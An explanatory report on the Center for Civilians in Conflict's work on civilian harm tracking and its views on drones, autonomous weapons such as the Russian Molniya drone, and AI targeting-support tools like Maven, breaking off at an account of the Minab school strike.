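# Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) on military AI and autonomous weapons

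## What is CIVIC, and how does it try to reduce civilian harm?

The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) is an international non-governmental organisation that tries to reduce the harm war does to civilians. Its staff talk to people who live in war zones, and advise and train the armed forces that fight there. In this report, civilian harm includes death, injury, loss of property or services, displacement and psychological damage, whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. CIVIC has published far less on artificial intelligence (AI) than on drones and military policy, and it applies to AI the methods it developed in its work on air strikes and artillery.

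### Origins

Marla Ruzicka, an American humanitarian, began documenting the civilian casualties of US operations in Afghanistan in 2001. In 2003 she founded the Campaign for Innocent Victims in Conflict (CIVIC, 2025). According to CIVIC (2023), the US military was not recording civilian casualties when it invaded Iraq in March 2003, so Ruzicka set out to do it herself. She started a door-to-door survey the day after Saddam Hussein's statue came down in Baghdad, according to Santa Clara University's *Marla Ruzicka*. She took families' accounts to American policymakers and commanders and asked for compensation. CIVIC's *History* credits her with helping to lay the foundation for some of the first US-funded programmes for civilian victims of war.

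A car bomb in Baghdad killed Ruzicka, 28, and her CIVIC colleague Faiz Ali Salim on 16 April 2005. The following month, President George W. Bush signed legislation naming the US fund for Iraqi war victims after her.

She wanted civilians harmed by a military operation to get help without anyone having to prove that the operation broke the law. CIVIC calls this help amends, which can be an acknowledgement, an apology, a payment or other assistance. The organisation later made the same demand of all warring parties, then widened its work from victims to all civilians before, during and after a conflict. It became the Center for Civilians in Conflict in September 2012 to reflect that wider scope, according to Devex's *Center for Civilians in Conflict*. It now works in Africa, Europe and the Middle East. Hichem Khadhraoui was its executive director when CIVIC (2025) announced a new amends project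 that November.

### How CIVIC works

CIVIC's work usually begins with interviews. It drew on more than a hundred for a 2011 study of Somalia, which was funded by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. People said they wanted formal systems for dealing with the harm that fighting forces had done them by accident, according to UNHCR's *Somali civilians say they want recognition for conflict losses* (2011). CIVIC learns from such interviews where the harm comes from and what victims would accept as a decent response.

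CIVIC then takes the findings to the armed forces. Muhammedally, who was one of CIVIC's regional directors at the time, wrote in *Counter-Terrorism Hangover or Legal Obligation* (2021) that she and her colleagues visit areas of fighting, study past operations and run training exercises for soldiers. She found that many militaries never practise with civilians present. They also tend to assume that civilians will leave a city before the battle, and some of those who stay die because of that assumption. According to CIVIC's *East Africa*, the organisation has trained more than 650 soldiers of Somalia's national army and 150 members of Kenya's defence forces. These figures do not show whether the soldiers behaved differently afterwards.

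Civilian harm tracking means that a military gathers data on the harm its own operations cause, then uses the data to change those operations and respond to the victims. Outside groups also count casualties, but they usually cannot see the military's own reports and cannot change its orders. CIVIC encourages forces to set up tracking cells, small staffs that work only on tracking.

CIVIC also presses for investigations and amends in individual cases. Its project for this work, launched in November 2025, grew out of a three-year pilot with the Zomia Center. The pilot gave more than thirty families an advocate in the United States and a field team near home. Families need this help even where a military has good procedures on paper. *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* (Hunke, Shiel and Voss, 2024), a joint study by CIVIC and the Stimson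 Center, found that the Pentagon's 2022 reform plan had not yet brought meaningful assistance to civilians harmed by US operations.

Finally, CIVIC tries to have its recommendations written into mandates and standing policy, so that they remain in force after a sympathetic commander leaves. Such policies, and the staff and procedures that support them, are collectively called civilian harm mitigation and response (CHMR). In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, CIVIC persuaded the United Nations to include a duty to mitigate risk to civilians in a combat brigade's mandate, according to ADF's *Efforts are Underway in Somalia and Elsewhere to Protect Civilians* (2015). In Mali, it helped secure a new post for an adviser on risks to civilians, but the post was still vacant in the autumn of 2014. Somalia's cabinet adopted a national policy on protecting civilians in April 2026, with technical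 support from CIVIC, but the government has not yet shown what it will do with the policy.

### A tracking cell in Somalia

The African Union Mission in Somalia (AMISOM) shows what this method can achieve and where it falls short. In 2010 and 2011, AMISOM was fighting al-Shabaab insurgents for control of Mogadishu, the capital. Al-Shabaab fired mortars from the crowded Bakara Market, AMISOM fired back, and civilians died.

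In February 2011, AMISOM, the African Union mission in Somalia, invited CIVIC, Bancroft Global and Roger Lane, a British general who had served in Afghanistan, to help revise its rules on indirect fire, meaning mortars and artillery that soldiers fire at targets they often cannot see. One of the main recommendations was to create a Civilian Casualty Tracking, Analysis and Response Cell. The UN Security Council wrote the cell into AMISOM's mandate in 2012, and the cell began tracking in June 2015. This account comes from *AMISOM takes steps to better protect civilians in Somalia*, an International Committee of the Red Cross teaching case that reprints the mission's statements and later research.

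Marla Keenan, then CIVIC's managing director, told the story to ADF slightly differently. She said her colleagues and a personal injury lawyer interviewed Somali refugees in the Dadaab camps in Kenya and circulated a report, and a British general got in touch soon afterwards. Grubeck (2011) wrote CIVIC's published report on Somalia between June and October of that year, months after the invitation, so it cannot be the one Keenan described. She may have had an earlier paper in mind. CIVIC was one of three advisers who helped to conceive the cell, and AMISOM alone owned and ran it. CIVIC says only that it "supported the adoption" of the fire policy and the tracking mechanism.

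The cell hears of incidents from sector commanders, police patrols, hospitals, clan elders, the press or the victims. Staff open a numbered file and check the allegation against other evidence. Serious cases, such as a death, go to a separate Board of Inquiry, to which the head of the mission usually appoints four people. The cell can then recommend an apology, a payment or, more rarely, help with earning a living, and an Amends Committee makes the final decision. The data should also go back to the people who plan future operations.

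In the best-known case, seven civilians died in an incident involving AMISOM troops in the town of Marka on 31 July 2015. Three weeks later, the head of the mission publicly apologised and announced the indictment of three of its personnel.

Most of the cell's work was more basic, and Bijl (2022) examined it in *Civilian harm reporting mechanisms*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX. A telephone line for victims worked so well that early on the staff could not keep up with the calls. An online form on the mission's website brought in no reports in 2020, which is unsurprising because many people in the country have no internet connection. The cell had seven staff that year, and when it began, none of its staff had specific training for the job. Money was a bigger problem. Rupesinghe (2019), in *The Civilian Casualty Tracking Analysis and Response Cell*, found that the mission had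 no fund for amends. It had one by the time of Bijl's study, but many payments that the committee had approved still never reached the families. A former officer of the cell told Bijl that the mission made more amends in 2020 than in the previous five years combined, which also suggests that it had made few before then.

According to Keenan, "civilian harm went down" under the fire policy once commanders issued directives on the causes. But she was speaking before the cell had started work, and ADF noted in the same article that nobody could count AMISOM's victims because harm wasn't being tracked. Global Observatory's *Inadequate Strategies to Protect Somalis Undermine Efforts to Defeat al-Shabaab* (2018) says the mission never fully applied the fire policy because it lacked the money for equipment and training. The best-supported success involves road accidents, a frequent cause of harm.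 AMISOM investigated them and changed its rules for drivers, and Bijl reports that vehicle-related harm then fell, though without figures.

Even a perfect cell would have covered only a small part of the civilian casualties in Somalia. Between January 2016 and mid-October 2017 UNSOM, the UN mission there, documented 2,078 civilian deaths and 2,507 injuries, and attributed four per cent of these casualties, or roughly 180 people, to AMISOM. Al-Shabaab accounted for sixty per cent.

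### Why CIVIC looks beyond the law

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, does not forbid all harm to civilians. It forbids attacks aimed at them and attacks whose expected incidental harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions. An attack can meet all these requirements and still kill civilians. If their relatives can complain only to a court, they get nothing, and the force responsible has no particular reason to ask whether a different weapon or an hour's delay would have prevented the deaths.

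Even when an attack is lawful, CIVIC asks whether the force could have prevented the harm and what it owes the victims now. AMISOM took up the second question in its own rules, which defined its payments as recognition for civilians it had harmed lawfully, "despite having no legal obligation to do so". The idea needed little explaining in Somalia, where custom already provides for collective compensation between clans.

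Some military lawyers think this goes too far. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*, Voss, Thibodeau and colleagues (2024) debated the issue with Charles Pede, formerly the US Army's most senior lawyer. Pede praised the Pentagon's new instruction on civilian harm and agreed that it creates no law, but he feared that critics would treat it as a binding standard anyway. He also feared its effect on commanders who had learned restraint in thirty years of peacekeeping and counterinsurgency. In 2020 he had spoken with six senior infantry commanders after a large training exercise. When an enemy in a city shelled them during the exercise, they did not fire back but checked with headquarters first, even though they believed they had the authority to fire. Pede thinks this habit could be fatal against an army as strong as their own.

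The Federalist Society's *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes*, an opinion piece that does not represent the society's position, makes the complaint more harshly. The Pentagon's instruction tells commanders to consider alternatives to a risky attack "even when the attack would be lawful". The author argues that this takes a judgement away from commanders and encourages enemies to hide behind human shields.

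The critics have the weaker legal case. A policy becomes customary international law only if states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. When a government labels a document as policy, as the Pentagon did in the first footnote of its plan, that is evidence that it does not believe the law requires what the document says. Jonathan Horowitz of the ICRC and Jessica Thibodeau, a State Department lawyer who spoke for herself, both made this argument in the debate. Horowitz worried more that officers who get used to thinking of civilian protection as policy may forget that the law already requires them to take feasible precautions.

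There is little evidence on either side about whether such policies make soldiers hesitate. Arguing CIVIC's side in 2021, Muhammedally wrote that US troops in Afghanistan and Iraq had mistaken farmers digging irrigation ditches for fighters, and that stricter rules on when to shoot helped them tell the two apart. Nobody was proposing the same rules for a column of enemy tanks. She also cited a study by the retired US colonel Chris Kolenda and others, which found that NATO's efforts to reduce civilian harm had not put its own troops at greater risk. But that finding comes from a counterinsurgency, and the critics are thinking of a war between large armies. Pede's evidence is an anecdote from an exercise. Muhammedally's better argument is that a large war will also be fought in cities. She had watched the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq, which was close to a conventional battle,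 and neither the Iraqi forces nor their allies were fully ready for the civilians they found there.

### Drones, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

These questions of prevention and response apply to any weapon. Newer weapons change the point at which a human makes the decision. People often use "drone", "autonomous weapon" and "military AI" interchangeably.

The crew of a remotely piloted drone flies it from somewhere else, watches its cameras and decides when to fire. On 29 August 2021, people wrongly chose the target of a US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children, as Hunke and colleagues recount.

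Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the weapon's sensors look for something that fits a general target profile, such as a certain shape, speed or radar signature, and a match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Close-in weapon systems, which defend ships against incoming missiles, can already work this way, normally with a human supervisor who can stop them. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, and even a landmine fits the definition. A drone that only steers itself, or locks on to a target that a person has picked, does not qualify.

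An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets, risks or actions to people, who then decide what to do. Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) gives the example of an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert its operators when a person already on a target list reaches a particular place. If such software mistakes a civilian for a fighter, harm follows only if somebody believes it and acts, whereas an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake attacks without waiting for a person's approval. This difference shrinks when people trust the software more than their own judgement and approve whatever it suggests.

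Some equipment can move between categories. In manual mode, the American Patriot missile system detects and selects a target, and an operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target by itself.

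## What has CIVIC found about drones, and why does it fear greater autonomy?

CIVIC has far more evidence about drones that people fly than about drones that select their own targets. Much of this evidence comes from the Protection of Civilians Trends Report, its annual survey of how civilians fare in war. CIVIC (2025) released the second edition, which covers 2024, on 21 October 2025.

### What the Trends Report counts

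Blomqvist and Omerović (2025) based the conclusions of *Protection of Civilians Trends Report 2024* on at least three independent primary sources, secondary data they judged highly credible, or a mixture of the two. The report includes a Civilian Protection Index, developed by CIVIC and the Institute for Economics and Peace, which scores 163 countries on 15 indicators. Some indicators measure violence, such as civilian deaths, while others measure trust in government or the freedom of civil society. Oddly, Russia ranked below Ukraine in 2024, mainly because Russians had little trust in their institutions and few independent media. A country's score is therefore a poor measure of any one weapon's effect.

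*Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* (2025), an article CIVIC published on the website Just Security, uses data from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that monitors conflicts. CIVIC counted an estimated 4,525 drone attacks in 2023 and 19,704 in 2024. It also reported a rise of 4,000 per cent since 2020, which implies roughly 480 attacks that year. Attacks therefore about doubled each year, on average, until 2023 and then more than quadrupled in 2024.

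The totals are much less certain than the trend. *Deadly Drones* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2025) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry bought 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024. Even if most of them never reached a target, a worldwide total of 19,704 must leave out many strikes or group them into larger events. Counts for Colombia also differ. ACLED recorded 149 drone attacks there in 2025 and Colombia's defence ministry recorded 333, though both recorded a steep rise (The Guardian, 2026).

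Most of the Colombian attacks targeted police, army patrols and rival armed groups. CIVIC's totals combine these attacks with strikes on civilians, so they cannot show how many civilians died or whether anyone meant to kill them. They also do not show whether a person or software chose the targets.

Casualty counts are closer to what CIVIC wants to know. The UN Human Rights Office found that drone strikes killed more than 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026 (Bernacchi, 2026, *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan*). In Ukraine, UN monitors verified that short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. In October 2026 alone, these drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380, according to the monitors' *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

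Those October casualties were 19 per cent of the month's total, while missiles and long-range drones accounted for 55 per cent. CIVIC wrote in its article that small drones had been the leading cause of civilian casualties in Ukraine for several months of 2025. They still are near the front, where the mission's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) attributes most deaths and injuries to them. But the recent rise in casualties across the country comes mainly from long-range weapons. CIVIC (2026) warned that civilian casualties in the first eight months of 2026 had already passed the total for 2025.

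### Living under drones

A Ukrainian man told CIVIC that three periods of the war had been the hardest: the invasion; the winter of 2022, when attacks cut heat and power; and 2024, when drones became common. He said of the autumn of 2023, "I slept so well". Now he lies awake wondering whether the drone overhead will hit his house or fly on. Sirens sound ten times a day. CIVIC interviewed him for the Beyond Compliance Consortium, a research project on harm and restraint in war.

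One man's account cannot show how common this is, but others have given similar ones. Elena, who lives in Luhansk, told Pabst (*Militaries are drone-happy but populations are living in terror*, 2026) that a drone sounds like an old motor scooter under the window that does not drive away. Her friend's son once lay in the bushes for about an hour because a drone was circling low above him. Danielle Bell, who heads the UN monitoring mission, said in July 2026 that many people from front-line communities describe feeling "hunted" when they shop, cycle or walk their dogs. Some residents told her mission that they had given up travelling by vehicle, while others waited for fog or darkness.

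Casualty counts leave out this kind of civilian harm, which can make people sicker and poorer even when no drone hits anything. CIVIC cites figures from Insecurity Insight, which collects data on threats to aid work. Until 2022, fewer than ten drone incidents a year affected healthcare or aid delivery. There were 84 in 2023 and 308 in 2024. On 14 August 2024, for example, a drone dropped several munitions on a clearly marked water truck in Kherson city. The attack killed two men who worked for an aid organisation, which then stopped distributing water, bread and gas in the area. Some aid groups have tried delivering supplies by drone, but CIVIC notes that people on the ground have trouble telling these drones from armed ones.

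### Working out who sent the drone

CIVIC's method depends on victims knowing which force harmed them, because they cannot otherwise ask anyone for an investigation or amends. CIVIC argues that cheap drones are depriving victims of this knowledge. Early in the century, a US military drone cost about $7 million and had a 66-foot wingspan. A small commercial drone now costs as little as $2,000, and a fighter can arm it by attaching an explosive. The people who launch it may be far from where it hits.

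CIVIC uses Somalia as an example of how drone strikes have become harder to attribute. Two decades ago, it writes, anyone could confidently trace a drone strike there to the US military. Today the Turkish and Emirati militaries, the Somali army, al-Shabaab and the Somali branch of Islamic State all use drones in the country. Lauren Spink, who led the Trends Report and has since left CIVIC, told Pabst that "it's getting harder to point the finger" in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo too, where the government, the M23 armed group and private military companies all fly drones.

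In 2012, CIVIC and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Clinic published *The Civilian Impact of Drones*, a study of the covert US drone programme in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. It examined how the US government protected civilians and responded to harm when it carried out strikes with some secrecy and outside full-scale military operations, according to the abstract in Tabsir's *On Drones*. The study drew on public documents, interviews with current and former officials, agencies' replies to requests for information and CIVIC's earlier field interviews, as beSpacific records. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, citing the study, reported that President Obama personally approved every target in Yemen and Somalia and about a third of those in Pakistan, and that the CIA decided the rest.

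US officials said their drones were precise and killed few civilians. CIVIC and Columbia accepted that nobody had disproved this, but they objected in a press release, reposted on a blog as *the civilian impact of drone strikes* (2014), that the claim hid important questions about civilian harm. Outside groups' estimates of deaths could not settle the matter either. In its own companion study, the Columbia Human Rights Clinic called them an "inadequate and dangerous substitute" for official figures.

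The main obstacle in 2012 was one government's secrecy, whereas now it is often the number of parties that could be responsible. CIVIC's 2025 article says that victims in the earlier period could at least seek redress. That is a little generous, because even after the Pentagon's 2022 reform plan, people who knew who had bombed them could still get nothing.

Attribution is also easier in some wars than in others. It is easier in Ukraine because short-range drones there fly about 30 kilometres at most, two armies face each other across a front line, and pro-Russian channels post videos of their own side's attacks. The UN monitors geolocated more than a hundred such videos from the Kherson region. They concluded that Russian attacks on government-held territory caused 89 per cent of civilian casualties from these drones. CIVIC's argument applies better to Somalia or eastern Congo, where several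 forces operate in the same places.

### Attacks that human control did not prevent

CIVIC's article moves quickly from drones to autonomy. It notes that people still operate most drones, but that a push towards AI and more autonomy "could further endanger civilians" and make accountability harder. It does not explain how. The executive summary of the Trends Report is less careful, because it groups drones with "other autonomous weapons systems", although most drones are not autonomous weapons.

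The best evidence on drones and civilians in Ukraine concerns drones that people operate. First-person-view drones, which send live video to the operator, caused most of the casualties that the UN monitors studied. The operator can follow a moving car and hit it, or drop a munition through the ventilation window in the roof of a bus. In principle, someone who can see this well should also be able to recognise a civilian.

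The monitors documented at least 237 attacks that killed or injured civilians in cars and buses showing no sign of military use. On 8 October 2024, a drone followed a 68-year-old man driving home with his wife after buying vegetables. He stopped, got out, pulled at his grey hair to show the operator his age, and raised his hands to show that he was unarmed. The operator dropped a shell on him, but he survived. Elsewhere in the Kherson region, a drone killed a 71-year-old man in the street. A local official said the Russians then posted the video and described him as a Ukrainian soldier.

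The monitors concluded that some operators appeared to have attacked civilians deliberately, which is a war crime. In parts of the Kherson region, the pattern of attacks was consistent with a policy of attacking any person or vehicle in a given area. Other attacks may have been mistakes. About two-thirds of the civilian casualties from drones were men, a higher share than from artillery or aerial bombs. The monitors suggested that operators may have assumed men were soldiers. Troops on both sides made such mistakes more likely by driving civilian cars.

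A person approved the strike on the man with the grey hair, so a rule requiring human approval for every strike would not have saved him. These casualties are strong evidence that live cameras and human control do not protect civilians from an operator who wants to hit them or does not care whether they are hit. CIVIC would need a separate argument to show that autonomy makes things worse, because these casualties are not evidence about autonomous weapons.

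### How autonomous are the drones in Ukraine?

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets (19), Oleksiy Svirin (41) and Roman Karpiy (48). Theirs are the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. The operators had sent the drone towards a particular area. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone then selected its target by itself. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside with still-readable object-recognition software, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*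 (2026).

If this account is right, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here. Much of it comes from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war, though outside specialists also examined the wreckage. In a foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), Jan Egeland of the Norwegian Refugee Council wrote more cautiously that in at least one reported case a drone with AI on board had "apparently selected a target without human oversight".

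The drone was probably one of many already in use. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, had reported many such drones over the region. Ukraine is also adopting drones with AI. Soldiers of its Khartiia brigade have described the Bumblebee, a drone made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, which can pick out a target from a stored set, lock on and steer itself to impact. It works with or without a pilot, even under jamming. More than 200 Ukrainian companies work on drones with AI, and the armed forces can order 46 of their products through a state marketplace, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026). The defence ministry wants machine vision on every drone at the front.

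Many of these products only help a drone navigate without satellite signals, steady its camera image, or guide it over the last stretch to a target a pilot has already chosen. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator. That month McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thought hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. CIVIC's remark that people operate most drones still seems to hold, but its worry about more autonomous ones is no longer hypothetical.

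### What autonomy could make worse

One reason to fear greater autonomy is that software may mistake civilians for soldiers. Recognising a vehicle doesn't reveal who is inside it, and soldiers in Ukraine sometimes drive civilian cars. An operator who notices a child can also choose to call off an attack. But the Zaporizhzhia strike is weak evidence of misidentification. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments across the area. The software may have made a navigation error without misidentifying the three people killed.

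CIVIC's argument about scale is stronger. Each short-range drone in the UN monitors' study normally needed an operator's attention, and its radio signal and battery life of about an hour limited its range. A drone that finds its own target needs no operator for the last part of the flight, and jamming the radio link will not stop it. Zakharchenko reports that the new Molniyas may also evade the detectors that give early warning. A commander who wanted to hit every vehicle in a district would need fewer soldiers willing to do it. Autonomy could therefore increase the deliberate attacks that people already carry out, as well as accidental ones.

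Greater autonomy would also complicate responsibility, though differently from cheap drones in Somalia. Investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike had little doubt about which country had sent the drone. It is harder to say which person is responsible for the choice of target when the operators picked only an area and somebody else wrote the software. Intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime, but a prosecutor must find a person who intended it. Software can sometimes help, because it may record what the weapon was built to look for. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's software because it was not encrypted.

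## Does CIVIC think AI can make targeting safer for civilians?

CIVIC's staff are more hopeful about AI that advises people than about weapons that attack by themselves. Lauren Spink, then its senior research adviser, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that she thought AI could help "militaries improve their track record on civilian casualties". Her comment appeared in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, published after June 2025. CIVIC has been more cautious in writing. In March 2026 it wrote a brief on the war in Iran with two monitoring groups, Airwars and Human Rights Activists in Iran. The passage on AI in targeting, reproduced in HRANA's *Joint Statement by HRA, Airwars, and CIVIC*, discusses only risks.

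Spink suggested that software could better predict how a given weapon would damage the infrastructure civilians depend on by accounting for local building materials and terrain. Militaries already use models to choose the bomb that will best destroy a target, and she wanted them to model the surroundings as carefully. Damage to infrastructure can affect people far from the blast. According to the March brief, a strike on Iran's Qeshm desalination plant disrupted the water supply of thirty villages.

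She also thought humans should remain accountable for what they attack, and she saw "a tension between the speed that AI could offer" and the slow work of finding out who is near a target.

### How a software check for civilians works

Palantir, the American company that makes the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, has demonstrated a tool called the Collateral Concern Check. Maven is an AI decision-support system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and attack targets.

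When an officer proposes a building as a target, the officer sets a radius around it and chooses which data the software should search. The search always includes the No Strike List, a worldwide register of certain civilian sites. The software reports any school, hospital or housing that these sources place within the radius. An optional AI tool searches messier material, such as aid workers' PDFs, recent videos and social media posts, and marks possible signs of civilians. The officer confirms or rejects each mark, and later checks can include the confirmed ones. Commanders can require several checks before a strike. Palantir's engineers told the magazine that a person should make the final decision.

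The check can fail at each step. The No Strike List can be out of date, which is why Palantir wants to add phone locations and fresh images. But those sources depend on people being online. During the first month of the Iran war, internet traffic there fell to about one per cent of its normal level, so a crowded street could have produced as little data as an empty one. People also move, so a photograph taken an hour ago doesn't show a bus that has just stopped outside. The software also won't report a school 150 metres away if the user sets the radius at 100 metres.

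A blank result therefore means only that the software found nothing where someone told it to look, but an officer in a hurry may take it to mean that nobody is there. CIVIC and its co-authors warned in March that operators may defer too much to an algorithm's assessment, and that the analysis may arrive faster than people can examine it.

### The case for protective AI

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) made the fullest case for such tools in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, before the present generation of AI. They worked at CNA, an American research organisation, and drew on its analysis of several thousand incidents. They complained that the debate about military AI had concentrated on keeping it from attacking civilians and had neglected the other legal duty, to take all feasible precautions. They first worked out how civilian harm happens, then looked for software that could prevent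 it.

They proposed four tools to begin with:

- an alert when someone enters the target area while the crew is concentrating on the target;
- a comparison of new images with those behind the original estimate of civilian harm, to catch, say, extra cars outside a house;
- a warning that the vehicle a crew is following is no longer the one it started with;
- recognition of protective symbols such as the red cross, which the Australian forces had already tried in field experiments.

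Each of these addresses a mistake that a more accurate bomb cannot fix. If a crew mistakes a family for fighters, a precise bomb will still hit the family. Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed the 2021 drone strike in Kabul and concluded that several of their tools might have helped to avert it, though they made that judgement in hindsight, already knowing which clue mattered. They called the report a first step and saw no military trying to acquire equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

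A case from Syria shows that the effect of an alert depends on how people respond to it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle near the compound that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. The first of the CNA tools is meant to detect passers-by whom soldiers have overlooked, but here the commander treated them as a threat.

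Shabibi, writing for Airwars, also looked at Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's software in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The article's headline makes a stronger claim, linking the introduction of AI to an increase in harm. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so a rise in harm after its introduction is not proof that the software caused it.

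### Gaza, and the objection about China

Spink gave Gaza as an example of speed taking priority over care. She cited a *Washington Post* investigation which found that the Israeli military had used up a list of Hamas targets compiled over years, then used AI tools to generate new ones to keep up the pace of strikes. The military had also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept in killing a high-level Hamas operative from one to fifteen, and Spink suggested that this increased casualties further. The Israeli military has replied that human analysts make the final decision on each target and that their decisions comply with the law of armed conflict.

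The reply does not answer Spink's point, because she had not claimed that software was choosing whom to kill. Commanders decided to keep up the pace of strikes and to accept more deaths. The software made the pace easier to keep up, but the higher limit on deaths would have endangered more civilians even if analysts had drawn up every target by hand. Gaza is therefore evidence about what a military may do with the time that AI saves. If a force halves the average harm of each strike but carries out three times as many strikes, it causes 50 percent more harm in total.

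David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, has the opposite worry. He considers these tools "very, very useful" but thinks the real obstacle was policy. Planners told him that in 2015 they might have to wait more than 45 days for approval to strike a target in Syria, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. He does not expect such checks to be used in a war with China. That war might involve tens of thousands of targets a day, including an invasion fleet at sea and a missile commander in a deep bunker, with no civilians around them.

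A Pentagon official, who spoke to the magazine anonymously, answered that speed puts civilians at much higher risk, and that Chinese jamming could divert weapons from military targets onto civilians. The official thought anything that made such a war even slightly less disastrous would be worth considering.

Deptula is right about the fleet and the bunker. But the magazine also reports that infrastructure would be a target in such a war, and civilians use infrastructure. And in the Iran war, the US military reported hitting 8,000 targets in the first three weeks, almost 400 a day, with many of the strikes in or near cities. Human review would also be difficult at the scale Deptula describes. To spend ten minutes on each of 10,000 targets a day, a military would need more than 200 officers working eight-hour shifts on nothing else.

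### Fewer people, faster assessments

Somebody has to keep the lists current, question the assumptions behind a target and record what happened after the strike. The Pentagon's 2022 reform plan (the CHMR action plan) was meant to provide those people. In the tracker that CIVIC and the Stimson Center published in November 2024, Hunke and colleagues found that the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 new posts. Regional commands were setting up teams to study the civilian environment, and the department had revived a school for "red teams", staff who challenge a unit's assumptions.

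The Pentagon did not sign its main instruction on civilian harm until December 2023, well over a year after the researchers had expected it, and this delayed everything that depended on it. Officials doubted that a planned database of civilian harm would be fully working by the September 2025 deadline. The study relied heavily on interviews with unnamed officials, and the Pentagon refused to show the researchers its revised doctrine. The study disclosed that one of its three researchers, Loren Voss, had helped draft the plan while working at the Pentagon.

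Much of this progress did not last. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up in 2023 to support CHMR across the US military, had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (The Intercept, 2026) cites these figures from the Center's annual report, which The Intercept obtained before publication. The civilian harm team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. The Army stopped paying for the database.

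In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the department had not fully implemented any of the plan's eleven objectives by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Military officials told the inspectors that the cuts raised the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. Wes Bryant, whom the department had forced out as the Center's chief of civilian harm assessments, called even the inspector general's report a whitewash.

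While it was losing staff, the Center developed a prototype AI assistant by adding civilian harm data to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already used. The assistant was meant to let military staff quickly analyse the civilian environment around an operation. In one Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 per cent. Several more Army units have asked for access.

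The figure measures only speed. It does not show whether the assistant found the same schools and clinics that a person would have found, whether it invented any, or whether anyone used the other 97 minutes to check. The organisers of an exercise could answer the first two questions by comparing the results with a map they knew to be correct. In a real war, the military would have to compare the assessments with the harm that followed, and the database it abandoned would have helped. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after the use of 13,629 munitions. Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran. Cooper said "There's no way we can corroborate that" when asked about reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

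Madison Hunke, CIVIC's US programme manager, responded to the loss of people and money but did not comment on the assistant in either article. Hunke said in response to the inspector general's findings that the Pentagon was "not complying with the law, nor its own policies", and called on Congress to fund and oversee the work. Hunke also said that the Center had had "minimal time to show value" but had still brought expertise to all parts of the military, and that with adequate resources it could transform how the military thinks about protecting civilians. A defence official told The Intercept that money would not have been enough, because Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff would have sidelined even a full-strength Center. This objection is serious, because Central Command can ignore a warning from 40 specialists as easily as one from software.

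### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, near a Revolutionary Guards base. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The March brief had reported at least 168 children killed.

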